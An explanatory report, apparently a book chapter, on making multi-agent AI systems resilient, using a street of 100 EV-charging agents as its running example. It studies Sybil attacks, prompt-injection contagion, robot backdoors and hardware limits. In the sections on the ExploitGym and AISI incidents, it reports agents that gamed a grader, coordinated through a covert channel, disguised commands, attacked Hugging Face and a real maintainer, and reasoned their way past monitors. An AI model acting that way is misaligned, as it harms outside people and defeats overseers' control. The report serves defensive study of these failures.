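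Results with real hardware are more modest. In *Exploiting Trust for Resilient Hypothesis Testing with Malicious Robots* (2022), robots reported traffic on a model road network while attackers invented extra robots. The computer combining the reports had to set a threshold for trust, and a stricter threshold would exclude more false reports but also more honest ones. According to a later version of the study (2023), its two methods reached the wrong conclusion 30.5% and 29.0% of the time when more than half the robots were malicious. These error rates are better than chance but far too high for controlling a transformer.

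### Language models that cannot settle on a number

The theorems show what a well-designed procedure can achieve, but language models left to talk among themselves may do much worse. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of Qwen3 models to agree on any whole number between 0 and 50 that one of them had started with. Even with no dishonest agents, they succeeded in only 41.6% of 600 runs. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of 16, and most failures were due to running out of time. As in Chen's game, suspicion led to delay, and merely mentioning that dishonest agents might be present cut the larger model's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

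In a similar experiment, a simple filter made agreement much more reliable. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, had 15 honest copies of a small Llama model try to agree on a number while other copies tried to prevent agreement. Before each model answered, ordinary code removed the six highest and six lowest proposals it had received. Groups with zero, two and four dishonest agents agreed in six, three and two of ten runs without the filter, and in all ten with it.

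The dishonest agents pushed towards extreme values, which the filter is designed to remove. Anand and Pappas point out that false reports within the honest range could get past it. This hardly matters for grid frequency, because honest readings differ by only 0.02 hertz. But honest departure times may range from five in the morning until noon, so a false one could be hours off without being filtered out.

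Both experiments used small models, and today's best models would probably agree more often. Even so, a few lines of code can combine meter readings faster and more predictably than agents can by talking to each other. The code should not rely on the confidence a sender reports, because a dishonest agent can report any level it likes. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) has the recipient calculate confidence instead.

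### One attacker with many names

These limits on faulty members offer little protection if one attacker can join many times. A group with 99 honest members and unsigned messages can tolerate 49 false identities but not 50. Signing the messages doesn't stop an attacker from joining repeatedly, because one attacker can hold many keys.

Suppose the attacker in the frequency example registers more meters, all reporting 52.00. The table compares four ways of combining these meters' reports with the four honest readings.

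| False identities | Simple average | Median | Weight of 0.05 each | Weight of 0.05 shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.40 | 50.00 | 50.02 | 50.02 |
| 5 | 51.11 | 52.00 | 50.12 | 50.02 |
| 20 | 51.67 | 52.00 | 50.40 | 50.02 |

The median fails as soon as the false meters outnumber the real ones. Low weights work against more false meters, but 20 identities with a weight of 0.05 each together count as much as one trusted meter, which brings the average back to 50.40. The last column stays at 50.02 because all the identities that seem to come from one source share a single weight.

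Harvard SEAS's *Do You Trust Me?* describes experiments in which robots tried to agree on a matter such as which way to head while attackers sent messages under invented names. The robots analysed the incoming radio signals to tell whether messages from supposedly different senders came from the same place, and learned to ignore the fakes. An attacker could still place real transmitters in several locations, but would have to pay for each one.

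Without physical evidence or a central authority, it is very hard to tell whether different identities belong to different agents. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* shows that the obvious tests fail except under unrealistic conditions. If each newcomer must solve a computing puzzle, an attacker with 50 times the computing power of the weakest honest member can join under 50 identities. If three existing members can vouch for a newcomer, three dishonest members can admit as many fake identities as they like.

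Certification can prevent Sybil attacks completely, but *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that someone must check, often in person, that nobody receives two certificates, and cancel stolen ones. Each meter on the street already has its own credential, so radio evidence is more useful for passing vehicles than for the meters.

### Setting checks by stakes, record and cost

A claim is worth checking when the chance that it is false, times the chance that the check would reveal the error, times the loss this would prevent, is greater than the value of the time and resources the check uses.

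Suppose a household reports that its car waited until after the peak to charge. If the report is false, charging did £3 of damage. Comparing the household meters with the transformer's meter costs almost nothing, so the operator should do it every night. An engineer's visit might cost £60, more than one night's damage would justify. But a meter that hides peak charging every night for a year allows £1,095 of damage. If a visit would certainly expose the fault, it is worth making when the chance of such a fault is above about 5.5%.

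A good record justifies checking an agent less often, but only gradually. As a rule of thumb, after *n* independent checks without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. That is 10% after 30 clean checks and 1% after 300. Unchecked work adds nothing to the record, so some random checks must continue.

An agent's record of good behavior is also weak evidence that it will keep behaving well once it can gain by cheating. *Trust-Based Algorithms for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Akgün, 2025) studied attackers that cooperate until a chosen moment, and proposes detecting them from a moving window of observations. *Multi-Agent Resilient Consensus under Intermittent Faulty and Malicious Transmissions* (Aydın, Akgün and colleagues, 2024) found that a fixed trust threshold misses agents that misbehave only now and then, and replaced it with one that changes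 over time. Neither method can undo the first large betrayal, so even agents with good records should face checks on actions that could do serious damage.

| Situation | How much to check |
|---|---|
| Little at stake, long clean record | Cheap comparisons every time; closer inspection at random |
| Little at stake, new or unknown source | Every claim, until a set number have passed |
| A lot at stake, such as an order to start all 100 chargers | Every time, against a separate source, whatever the record |
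| After a failure | The source that failed, and others with the same maker or software, until a set number of checks are clean |
| Many sources agree | Whether they are physically separate, before counting them |

The operator should also decide in advance what happens when a check doesn't finish in time. If the chargers can't confirm an order to start by six o'clock, they could fall back on the default schedule they need anyway for server failures. For most households, rejecting a genuine order would then only delay charging.

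## Withstanding hostile, compromised and misaligned agents

Suppose 100 chargers switch on at six despite the levy. A criminal may have wanted a blackout, the households' agents may have read a malicious message, or the agents may have adopted a goal that nobody gave them. The transformer overloads in every case, but a safeguard against one cause may not stop another.

### Saboteurs, hijacked agents and agents with their own aims

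A hostile agent serves an owner who wants to cause harm. That owner can invent identities, bribe oracles or break into protected processors, but can also simply sign up and break the rules. The levy deters people who want a little more convenience but hardly affects a saboteur. Blacking out a street by starting 61 cars at the peak costs only £73.20 (61 × £1.20).

A compromised agent belongs to an honest household but follows an attacker's instructions, usually because it read something containing a prompt injection, such as a web page of electricity prices. Its signature and attestation remain valid, and the household pays the levy instead of the attacker.

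A misaligned agent pursues an aim that neither its owner nor an attacker gave it, often a distorted version of its task. If a developer trained it to keep bills low, it might discover that altering the meter's readings works better than waiting. It would have had no reason to alter them without a levy.

| Safeguard | Attacker's own agent | Honest agent under an attacker's control | Agent with its own aim |
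|---|---|---|---|
| One credential per meter | Keeps out anyone without a meter | No help | No help |
| Attestation of the program | Exposes an altered program | No help if the attack came through something the agent read | No help if the approved program is at fault |
| Levy on peak charging | Deters a cheat but not a saboteur | Charges the wrong person | Works only if the agent responds to the bill and can't alter the meter |
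| Good record | An attacker can build one first | Misleading | Misleading if the agent behaves well only when watched |
| Check before each action | Works unless bypassed | Works unless bypassed | Works unless bypassed |

The check before each action applies to hostile, compromised and misaligned agents because it doesn't depend on why an agent acts. Two incidents in July 2026 showed that capable agents will look hard for ways around such barriers.

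### Twelve hundred agents on one message board

In early July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through a specific flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they did instead. The AI evaluator METR carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

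An estimated 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to exploit in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of one another in a service they all used to download software. They turned it into a message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and ran their own code on its servers.

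The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how ExploitGym graded them. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct data for any task without completing it. But they believed that the grader would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated. They hoped to find out more about the grader at Hugging Face. According to METR, OpenAI had never set up a check for cheating in that record, so the agents could probably have passed by submitting the data they already had.

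Together, they also achieved things that METR thinks a single agent could not have. One agent handed out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that would inform the group but were likely to ruin their own chances of passing. Agents also learned to disguise some of their commands, and about 7% of the records METR examined contained small tests of this technique.

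When the attack began, 533 agents were already active on the board, and more than 90% of them soon joined the attack. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. In the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) says that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic grader. At least one agent refused to take part because it judged the attack malicious, according to a passage a reader quotes in LessWrong's discussion of the investigation.

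The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the account of the agents' motives. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents involved. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had misled the investigators. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation could cover, and the investigators agreed with the company to limit it to seven questions.

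The first lesson for the street is that agents can communicate through any service they share, even one not designed for messages. If all 100 chargers can write to the same update server, they are not isolated. The second lesson is about impossible instructions. If a manufacturer's default settings demand both a full battery by eight every evening and no levy payments, every agent of that make has the same reason to interfere with the meter. Agents should therefore be able to report that a task is impossible without being scored lower for it.

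### A test that reached real people

The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a similar challenge, with internet access on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. IT Brief UK reports that separate agents also appeared to collaborate by reusing material that others had left in public places.

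During the attack, Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether this was an honest mistake. They simulated the situation and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it kept attacking in every run, even after 16 edits. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

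Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument about whether the maintainer was real, and every one they saw a model use supported the conclusion that would let the attack continue. For instance, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project included instructions for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers also use. Such arguments can also mislead a monitor. In a similar incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged the model's conduct, because the model's reasoning made the conduct look acceptable.

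The researchers then placed eight models in 100 other simulated challenges. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the test and, when it did not, the main reason given in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
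| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A rate of zero can therefore have different explanations. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might behave worse where attacking is easier. Opus 5.5 gave a better reason, but the newer Claude models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better values and how much from recognising the test. GPT-6 Astra's result is also uncertain, because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tools' responses were fake, and it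 might have behaved differently with real ones.

An assessor who asks a charging agent whether it would ever overload the transformer should not rely much on the answer, since Mythos 5 gave correct answers about harm and then caused it. The practical obstacles are more encouraging, because they stopped some models when the models' own judgement had not. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly concludes that the institute's own test environments must "prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected".

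### How far one bad agent's influence spreads

A single agent can badly disrupt a group just by being obstructive. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) had a professor's agent arrange a meeting with the agents of several teaching assistants. When all the agents were honest and shared a group conversation, a group with three assistants succeeded in nine of ten runs. The researchers then told one assistant's agent to answer promptly but keep making excuses. Successful runs fell to zero when every agent used GPT-5.4, and to three in ten when the professor's agent used Claude Opus 4.8. With five assistants, they fell from six to one in the GPT-5.4 setup and from eight to five in the Claude setup.

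The awkward agent succeeded because nobody had said how many people had to attend or who could postpone the meeting. Simple rules would remove much of this power to obstruct. On the street, an agent that hasn't agreed to a charging time by five o'clock could get the default schedule, and the other agents could carry on without waiting.

Lies also worked when Chugh and colleagues had one agent falsely tell another that an existing appointment had been cancelled. The victim gave up the appointment in all ten runs with GPT-5.4 alone, and in two or three of ten when Opus was involved. Some victims did so even after noting that nobody had confirmed the cancellation.

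Worse, an agent that accepts a malicious message may pass it on. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that such an infection can start with another organisation's agent and arrive by a route that the victim's owner can neither see nor control. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (2026) calculates when one compromised agent can start an outbreak. If each message reaches *k* agents and has a chance *p* of taking over any one of them, each compromised agent takes over *k* × *p* others on average. The infection tends to grow if *k* × *p* is above one and dies out if it is below one.

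| Agents reached, *k* | Chance of takeover, *p* | *k* × *p* | Likely result on the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 (a board that everyone reads) | 2% | 1.98 | Grows |
| 99 | 0.5% | 0.50 | Dies out after about 2 agents |
| 4 (immediate neighbours) | 30% | 1.20 | Grows |
| 4 | 20% | 0.80 | Dies out after about 5 agents |

The last figure is the sum 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + ..., which equals 5. Only the product of the number of recipients and the chance of takeover matters, so halving either helps equally, but halving the number of recipients is usually easier. A model that resists 98% of malicious messages is not safe enough on a board that all 100 agents read.

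The formula treats every message as equally persuasive, however far it has travelled. *Mind Viruses* (2026) found that ideas passed between agents spread less well when they had to go through more intermediaries. Real outbreaks among agents that talk only to their neighbours may therefore be smaller than the formula predicts.

Honest agents can also amplify harm without anyone taking them over. If a compromised agent posts a false forecast of almost free electricity at seven, 99 honest agents may correctly conclude from it that seven is the best time to charge. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* notes that defences that protect each agent from infection don't address this.

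Total results can also hide the damage. In *Colosseum* (2026), dishonest agents kept telling a group that one member was away all week. Belief in the lie grew roughly in proportion to the number of liars, but the group's overall scheduling result suffered less. If agents spread the same lie about the care worker, the transformer's load could look normal while she lost every evening slot. The operator should therefore check what each household receives as well as the total load.

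### Sixty-one homes with the same software

A flaw in shared software can affect every copy at once, whereas an infection needs time to spread. Suppose that after supplying the houses, the transformer has 420 kW to spare, enough to charge 60 cars at 7 kW each. If 61 homes use the same agent, one flaw that starts all their cars charging can overload the transformer, even if the other 39 agents work perfectly. If 20 of those 39 homes are already charging for good reasons, a flaw affecting 41 homes is enough.

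The flaw could be an ordinary bug, such as an update that mishandles the end of British Summer Time, or a vulnerability to a particular malicious message, since copies of one model tend to react to the same text in the same way. In the ExploitGym incident, about 95% of the agents were copies of a single internal model.

Using several suppliers reduces this risk. Suppose each make of agent has a 1% chance each year of a fault that starts all its cars at the peak. If all 100 homes use one make, the transformer has a 1% chance of overloading each year. With three makes in 33, 33 and 34 homes, a single fault starts at most 34 cars, so an overload would require two makes to fail on the same evening. If their faults are independent, the chance that two fail even in the same year is about 3 × 0.01², or 0.03%. Small failures become more common, though, because the chance that at least one make fails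 in a year rises to about 3%.

The benefit disappears if two of the three makes rely on the same thing, such as a language model or a website that supplies prices, because together they could start charging 66 cars. The operator should ask each manufacturer which model, update server and data sources its agents use, and limit how many homes depend on any one of them. A limit of 60 is too high if other cars may be charging, so 40 would be safer.

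Chugh and colleagues provide some evidence that attacks transfer imperfectly between models. The false claims they refined on GPT-5.4 always worked there but mostly failed on groups that included Opus. Opus may just be harder to fool, so this is only weak support for mixing models. Different makes can also disagree about conventions, like the models in Hammond and colleagues' simulations that pulled over to opposite sides for an ambulance. Every make on the street would have to use the same format for times and requests, and someone would have to test them together.

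### Limits at the point of action

A malicious message usually has to get past several stages before it can cause physical harm. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) analyses the simplest attack on a robot that takes instructions through a language model. The attacker has to get the instruction into the system, the model has to turn it into an unsafe plan, and the system has to send the resulting commands without catching the problem. Blocking any one of these steps stops the attack. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) explains that connecting several agents makes the first step easier, because each agent's messages, tools and memory give the attacker another way in.

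*From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026) planted backdoors in a model that controls a robot. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the model misbehave when it sees a certain trigger. Backdoors in the model's ordinary written reasoning often had no physical effect because they didn't survive translation into the robot's fixed command format. Backdoors aimed at that format did work, and the robot still performed its normal tasks well. Adding a second model to compare each command with the user's request made the attacks succeed much less often but slowed the robot considerably.

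A delay of a few seconds matters for a moving robot arm but not for a car that will charge for an hour and a half. For street charging, the weakness of having a second model check the first is that both may have the same blind spots, especially if they come from the same company. A limit built into the charger's hardware avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a model's understanding.

Dividing the spare 420 kW equally gives each of the 100 chargers 4.2 kW. If an electrician sets every charger to that maximum, all of them can run at once without overloading the transformer, whatever their agents decide. However, cars will charge more slowly. Adding 10 kWh takes about 2 hours 23 minutes at 4.2 kW, compared with 1 hour 26 minutes at 7 kW, and households will notice the difference on evenings when they are in a hurry.

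A more flexible design would allow 7 kW only while the charger keeps receiving a signal that the transformer has spare capacity. If the signal stops, the charger drops to 4.2 kW. The signal should come from a simple device at the transformer that accepts no messages from the agents. The charger must also keep its limit in a component that software updates cannot change, or the same faulty update could start charging the car and remove the limit.

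The transformer should have a fuse or breaker as a last resort, but this protects the transformer by cutting power to the street. That would give a saboteur who wants a blackout what they want, and it could endanger someone who depends on medical equipment at home. The chargers' limits should therefore take effect well before the fuse or breaker cuts the power.

An attacker could also do harm by stopping cars from charging. If the attacker instructed all 100 agents to wait forever, the transformer would be safe, but nobody could drive to work. To guard against this, each charger can have a timer that starts charging at 3 a.m. if the car has received no electricity. At 4.2 kW, each car would have its 10 kWh by about 5:25 a.m., but the care worker who needed her car at 10 p.m. the night before would still have missed her shift.

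### Permissions, separation and removal

Narrow permissions reduce what any bad agent can do before the hardware limits take effect. A charging agent needs to choose when one car charges and how much to spend, but it doesn't need to install software, browse the web or control other chargers. If it accepts only numbers, such as a price for each half hour, most prompt injections can't reach it. But it then can't read a household's explanation that a power cut emptied the battery, so a person or a separate program has to handle such requests.

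The surest way to stop agents from infecting one another is to stop them from talking, but they need to talk to bargain and share out the night hours. Even keeping an agent's own conversations separate can make it fail at its task. When the professor's agent in Chugh and colleagues' study ran on Opus and kept each of its conversations with seven assistants separate, it never managed to arrange the meeting, because it couldn't combine their replies. With one memory for all the conversations, it succeeded in nine of ten runs.

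The street could let its agents send requests to one central scheduler instead of to each other. That keeps the agents apart, but the scheduler can now reach all 100 homes, so it should be a conventional program that accepts only numbers in a fixed format. A language model would be a riskier scheduler. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites work in which a coordinating agent could be led to call unsafe agents or functions even though the individual agents resisted the same malicious request.

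The operator can control admission because it already gives each meter one credential and can refuse agents running untested software. Removal is harder because the operator may notice the problem late. If each newly compromised agent takes over two others in the next ten minutes and then stops, 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 agents are compromised after 50 minutes, enough to overload the transformer. Suspension has to be automatic because a committee that meets the next morning would act too late.

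Removing the first attacker may not end an outbreak. *INFA-Guard* (2026) found that infected agents kept spreading harmful messages, so a group could still collapse after its defenders had dealt with the original attackers. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends recording where each message or piece of shared memory went, so that a correction can follow the same routes. This record needs storage and reveals who interacted with whom.

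Attackers can also get honest members removed. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher posing as an agent's owner told it that someone was dangerous. Within minutes the agent had repeated the false accusation to other people in the laboratory. If agents on the street could vote to expel a neighbour, an attacker could use the same trick to expel the care worker. Suspensions should depend on meter readings or evidence about the software, and a suspended household should move to the default schedule instead of losing electricity. A mistaken suspension would then usually only delay the household's charging.

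| Defence | What it costs | What it doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | The agent can't handle unusual requests | Misuse of the powers it still has |
| Separation | Less bargaining, and worse coordination | Contact through services that the agents share |
| Varied suppliers | More testing, and more frequent small faults | Faults in parts that the suppliers have in common |
| Hardware limit on each charger | Slower charging on busy evenings | Unfair schedules, and cars that don't charge |
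| Admission and automatic removal | Delays for new software, and some wrongful suspensions | Harm done before anyone detects it |

### Safe models or a safe environment

Some people think such defences don't address the underlying problem. A commenter in the forum thread *No amount of cooperation philosophy is going to save us* argues that each AI system must first share our aims. On this view, the Hugging Face attack didn't depend on group dynamics, because every agent in it already put reaching its goal ahead of obeying the law or avoiding damage.

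The evidence partly supports this. The agents started trying to cheat before they found one another. Most joined an attack they recognised as wrong, but one that judged it differently stayed out. Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project without encouragement from a group. Neither incident would have happened if the models had respected the limits of their tasks.

The group mattered to the attack, though the commenter dismisses it. The agents on the message board recruited newcomers, divided up the work and persuaded some members to sacrifice their own chances. The investigators did not establish how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face on their own, but the attack relied on discoveries agents had shared with one another.

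In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Bariach and Law (2026) argue for designing the environment in which agents operate. They compare AI agents to 100 fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on return with the only catch, which gives the others a reason to ignore the next warning. Bariach and Law accept that training safe models remains essential and unsolved, but argue that well-behaved agents will always have to deal with badly behaved ones, and that agents lack the laws and reputations that restrain people. Chugh and colleagues propose to provide some of what is missing through a shared software layer that would establish identities, keep messages in order, enforce rules about who may say what, and support investigations afterwards.

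Safe models would not be enough on the street, because 100 agents that faithfully serve their households still overload the transformer unless there is a levy. Honest agents can also act on a false forecast or believe a lie about a neighbour. But no rule at the transformer will make an agent correctly judge when the nurse needs her car.

A designed environment can achieve more when there are fewer ways to cause harm. All the charging power passes through 100 chargers and one transformer, and an engineer can limit each of them without knowing what any agent intends. OpenAI's agents had a much larger environment, and nobody had thought that they might meet through a service for downloading software. If the charging agents could also browse the web, install programs and hire other agents, the operator could no longer list every way to cause harm, and the street's safety would depend far more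 on the models themselves.

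## Testing the system and deciding how much authority to give it

Hardware limits stop the chargers from overloading the transformer, but the operator still doesn't know whether the whole system will charge people's cars every night. Each manufacturer can test its own agent, but that isn't enough, because 100 agents overloaded the street even though each did its job properly.

### What a test must measure

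In *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, Australia's Gradient Institute recommends that firms whose agents share a resource test them together, in conditions close to real use, and share the results. If other firms won't take part, a manufacturer can build stand-ins for their agents, perhaps from copies of its own. The results then depend on how well the manufacturer has guessed the other agents' behavior.

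Suppose four firms each offer the street a scheduler. Each scheduler runs for 30 nights in a simulator while a hired team tries 50 times to make it break its rules.

| Scheduler | Cars ready on time | Successful attacks | Cost to the next street |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0 of 50 | £0 |
| B | 99% | 20 of 50 | £0 |
| C | 99% | 1 of 50 | £400 a night |
| D | 97% | 2 of 50 | £0 |

Scheduler A is secure because it refuses every request it can't confirm, but this leaves most cars uncharged. Scheduler B accepts almost any request. Scheduler C scores best on usefulness and security alone, but it sends the cars to the public chargers round the corner, where they damage the neighbours' transformer. The operator should choose Scheduler D, provided the chargers' own limits would have contained the two attacks that succeeded.

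The attackers must be free to change their methods when they meet a defence. Passing a test with a fixed list of 50 malicious messages shows only that a scheduler resists those 50, and its developer may have trained it on them.

The test should also include deliberate failures. Engineers can switch off the scheduler's server at half past five, freeze a meter's reading or delay every message by ten minutes, then check that the chargers move to their default schedule. An agent can also act on an outdated permission. Gradient Institute describes a company that lowers its purchasing agent's spending limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during a long negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. On the street, a tester could cut a household's limit from £2 to 50p at four o'clock and see whether the agent still agrees to pay £1.50 at five.

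Agents may behave well only because they expect someone to be watching. To test for this, Gradient Institute suggests changing what the agent reads about monitoring while keeping everything else the same. If an agent tampers with its meter only when told that nobody is monitoring it, its good results in other tests are little evidence that it will behave well unobserved. If it behaves the same whether it is told that it is monitored or not, the result is harder to interpret, because the agent may not have believed either statement.

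### ARIA's Arena

The largest planned test of this kind is the Arena in ARIA's Scaling Trust programme. ARIA's *Request for Proposal* (2026), published in March, separates benchmarks, which an agent takes alone, from challenges, in which several agents interact. In a challenge, each agent receives a task and a set of security policies, such as not leaking data. Its utility score measures how well it did the task, and its security score measures how well it followed the policies. ARIA wants to plot both scores on one graph, because an agent could avoid leaking data by never communicating, but it would then be useless for the task.

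Ordinary teams enter agents that try to do well on both scores, while red teams enter agents built only to make the others break their policies. ARIA tentatively planned to share £250,000 in prizes each quarter among the active challenges and to award a £1m grand prize each season. It also planned to enter its own agent and red team as a baseline, and to publish transcripts so that others could study the failures.

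A contest that pays people to attack a system can itself be attacked or cheated. ARIA asked bidders how they would stop agents from escaping the test environment, teams from entering under multiple names, and competitors from stealing each other's code. It also planned an independent committee to advise on safety, including on challenges that might teach agents dangerous skills.

The March plan was for a digital Arena that would launch in October 2026 and add physical equipment later. ARIA now describes a physical space in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy. They will trade, make payments, operate machines and sell real products, while red teams earn rewards for demonstrating weaknesses. ARIA is building it with Andon Labs, BT6 and Amodo Design, and expects it to go live in early 2027.

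The Arena should produce better evidence than a fixed benchmark, because its attackers can learn. But its two scores would still rank scheduler C first unless the designers of a challenge also count losses to people outside the deal, which they could do by giving the next street a budget and reporting what happened to it. ARIA doesn't promise to equalise competitors' computing power, so a high score may reflect more computing power rather than a better design. A red team that finds a flaw worth millions to criminals might also not reveal it for a share of £250,000.

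### Mechanism cards and Pact

A test result is hard to reuse if nobody has written down exactly what was tested. AI companies publish model cards, which describe a model's purpose, tests and limitations. The mechanism cards that Tewolde proposes would do the same for cooperation mechanisms. Besides requirements and known failures, a card would state the mechanism's formal guarantees, the version that was tested and its measured performance. A card for the street's levy might look like this:

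| Entry | The levy on peak charging |
|---|---|
| Needs | A meter at every charger; a way to collect payment; authority over all 100 connections |
| Guarantee | If meters are accurate and a peak slot is worth £1, any levy above 97p makes waiting the better choice, whatever the neighbours do |
| Version tested | £3.03 levy; meters that detect 99% of peak charging and wrongly bill 1% of waiting households |
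| Performance | Contracts worked well in games with up to three players; untested with 100 households |
| Known failures | Saboteurs who don't mind paying; agents that alter the meter; load that moves to the next street |

The fourth row is the most useful because it would prevent a salesperson from presenting a proof as a field trial. Tewolde also wants evaluations to identify who bears the burdens of cooperation. He is studying whether mechanisms that help agents cooperate also help them collude against outsiders.

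A card describes a mechanism in words, which two agents may interpret differently. *Pact* (Gopinathan, Feser et al., 2026) describes a programming language in which agents could write the agreement itself. It builds on choreographic programming, where a programmer writes a whole exchange once and software derives each party's program from it. For every message one program sends, another has a matching step to receive it, so the parties can't get stuck waiting for each other.

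An ordinary choreography specifies what the parties do but not why they would do it. Pact adds three kinds of statement:

- a choice, such as the price a seller asks;
- a value, which names something a party cares about, such as the quality of a book;
- a fact about the world that no party chooses, such as whether the book is actually good.

With these additions, every Pact program is also a game that software can analyse. Gopinathan and colleagues analysed the sale of a book whose quality only the seller knows. Their solver works out what each party should do by having that party simulate the other. At the simplest level, the buyer assumes that a high price means a good book, so it is more likely to accept as the price rises. A seller who anticipates this asks a high price for every book, whatever its quality. When the simulations go deeper, the buyer learns to rely less on the price, and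 its chance of accepting varies less from one price to another. This partly reproduces the "market for lemons", George Akerlof's 1970 account of how hidden quality undermines trade.

The same analysis would be useful on the street. Suppose the operator gives free evening slots to households that report an urgent need. Households without one gain by reporting it anyway, so the operator soon learns nothing from the reports. A solver could reveal this problem before anyone installs the scheme.

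Pact isn't ready for that yet. The bookseller result comes from running a solver on a two-party example, and Gopinathan and colleagues call the work preliminary. They still have to prove that the translation from program to game is correct, and are only beginning to look at automatic checks for whether parties benefit from being honest. Each party must also supply its own beliefs about what the others want, since no sensible agent would honestly reveal what it wants, and the analysis will be wrong if those beliefs are wrong.

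An ARIA-funded project starts from negotiation instead. In *Benchmarking automated mechanism design*, Marro reports that language-model agents can agree on contracts and enforce them by writing them as smart contracts. The project showed this for two agents, and Marro wants to extend it to as many as 1,000. A smart contract still depends on meters for its data, so Marro's claim that the enforcement is impossible to undermine is too strong.

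### What already runs real infrastructure

Automatic control of shared infrastructure is well established, but most of it has relied on software simpler than language-model agents. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies from seven countries, describes where each kind of model is usually used. Small predictive models close to the machinery balance loads or detect faults. Language models are typically used in the business offices, on data copied out of the control network.

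One of the closest real counterparts to the street is Surtrac, a traffic-light system that Stephen Smith and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University installed at nine junctions in Pittsburgh in 2012. A computer at each junction detects approaching vehicles, plans when to change its lights, and sends the neighbouring junctions a forecast of the traffic to expect. It uses ordinary optimisation, not a language model, and revises the plan every few seconds. In the pilot, average travel times fell by about a quarter and waiting times by about 40%.

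Machine-learning systems have also controlled large machinery. In 2016, Google had neural networks recommend settings for cooling its data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. In 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind announced that the system was setting the controls itself. Every five minutes, it predicted how different settings would affect energy use and chose the best one within safety limits. The local control system checked each choice before applying it, and staff could take back control at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

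Both cases show that software can coordinate or control real equipment well, and Google's move from advice to control is a good model for the street. But one city owned all the traffic lights and one company owned the data centres, so there were no separate owners who could gain by cheating each other. The cases therefore provide little evidence of how 100 agents would behave if each agent's owner gained 97p by breaking an agreement.

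*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on language-model agents for infrastructure, covering power systems, vehicles and robots, large computers, and communication networks. It finds the same gaps in all four fields: no guarantee of safety when conditions change or someone attacks, no standard tests of trustworthiness, too little formal checking and live monitoring, and inadequate human oversight. Benchmarks also often don't match what operators need. The paper recommends a common system of graded certification, like those in aviation and car safety, where more dangerous functions require stronger evidence.

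### What official guidance recommends

CISA and its partners say that language models in industrial control "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because the models can invent plausible but false information. The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is in the loop. They recommend starting on test equipment, moving to realistic hardware that isn't in service, and only then testing in live operation. They also advise operators to set thresholds for returning to control without AI, and to have staff keep practising manual control so that they can take over.

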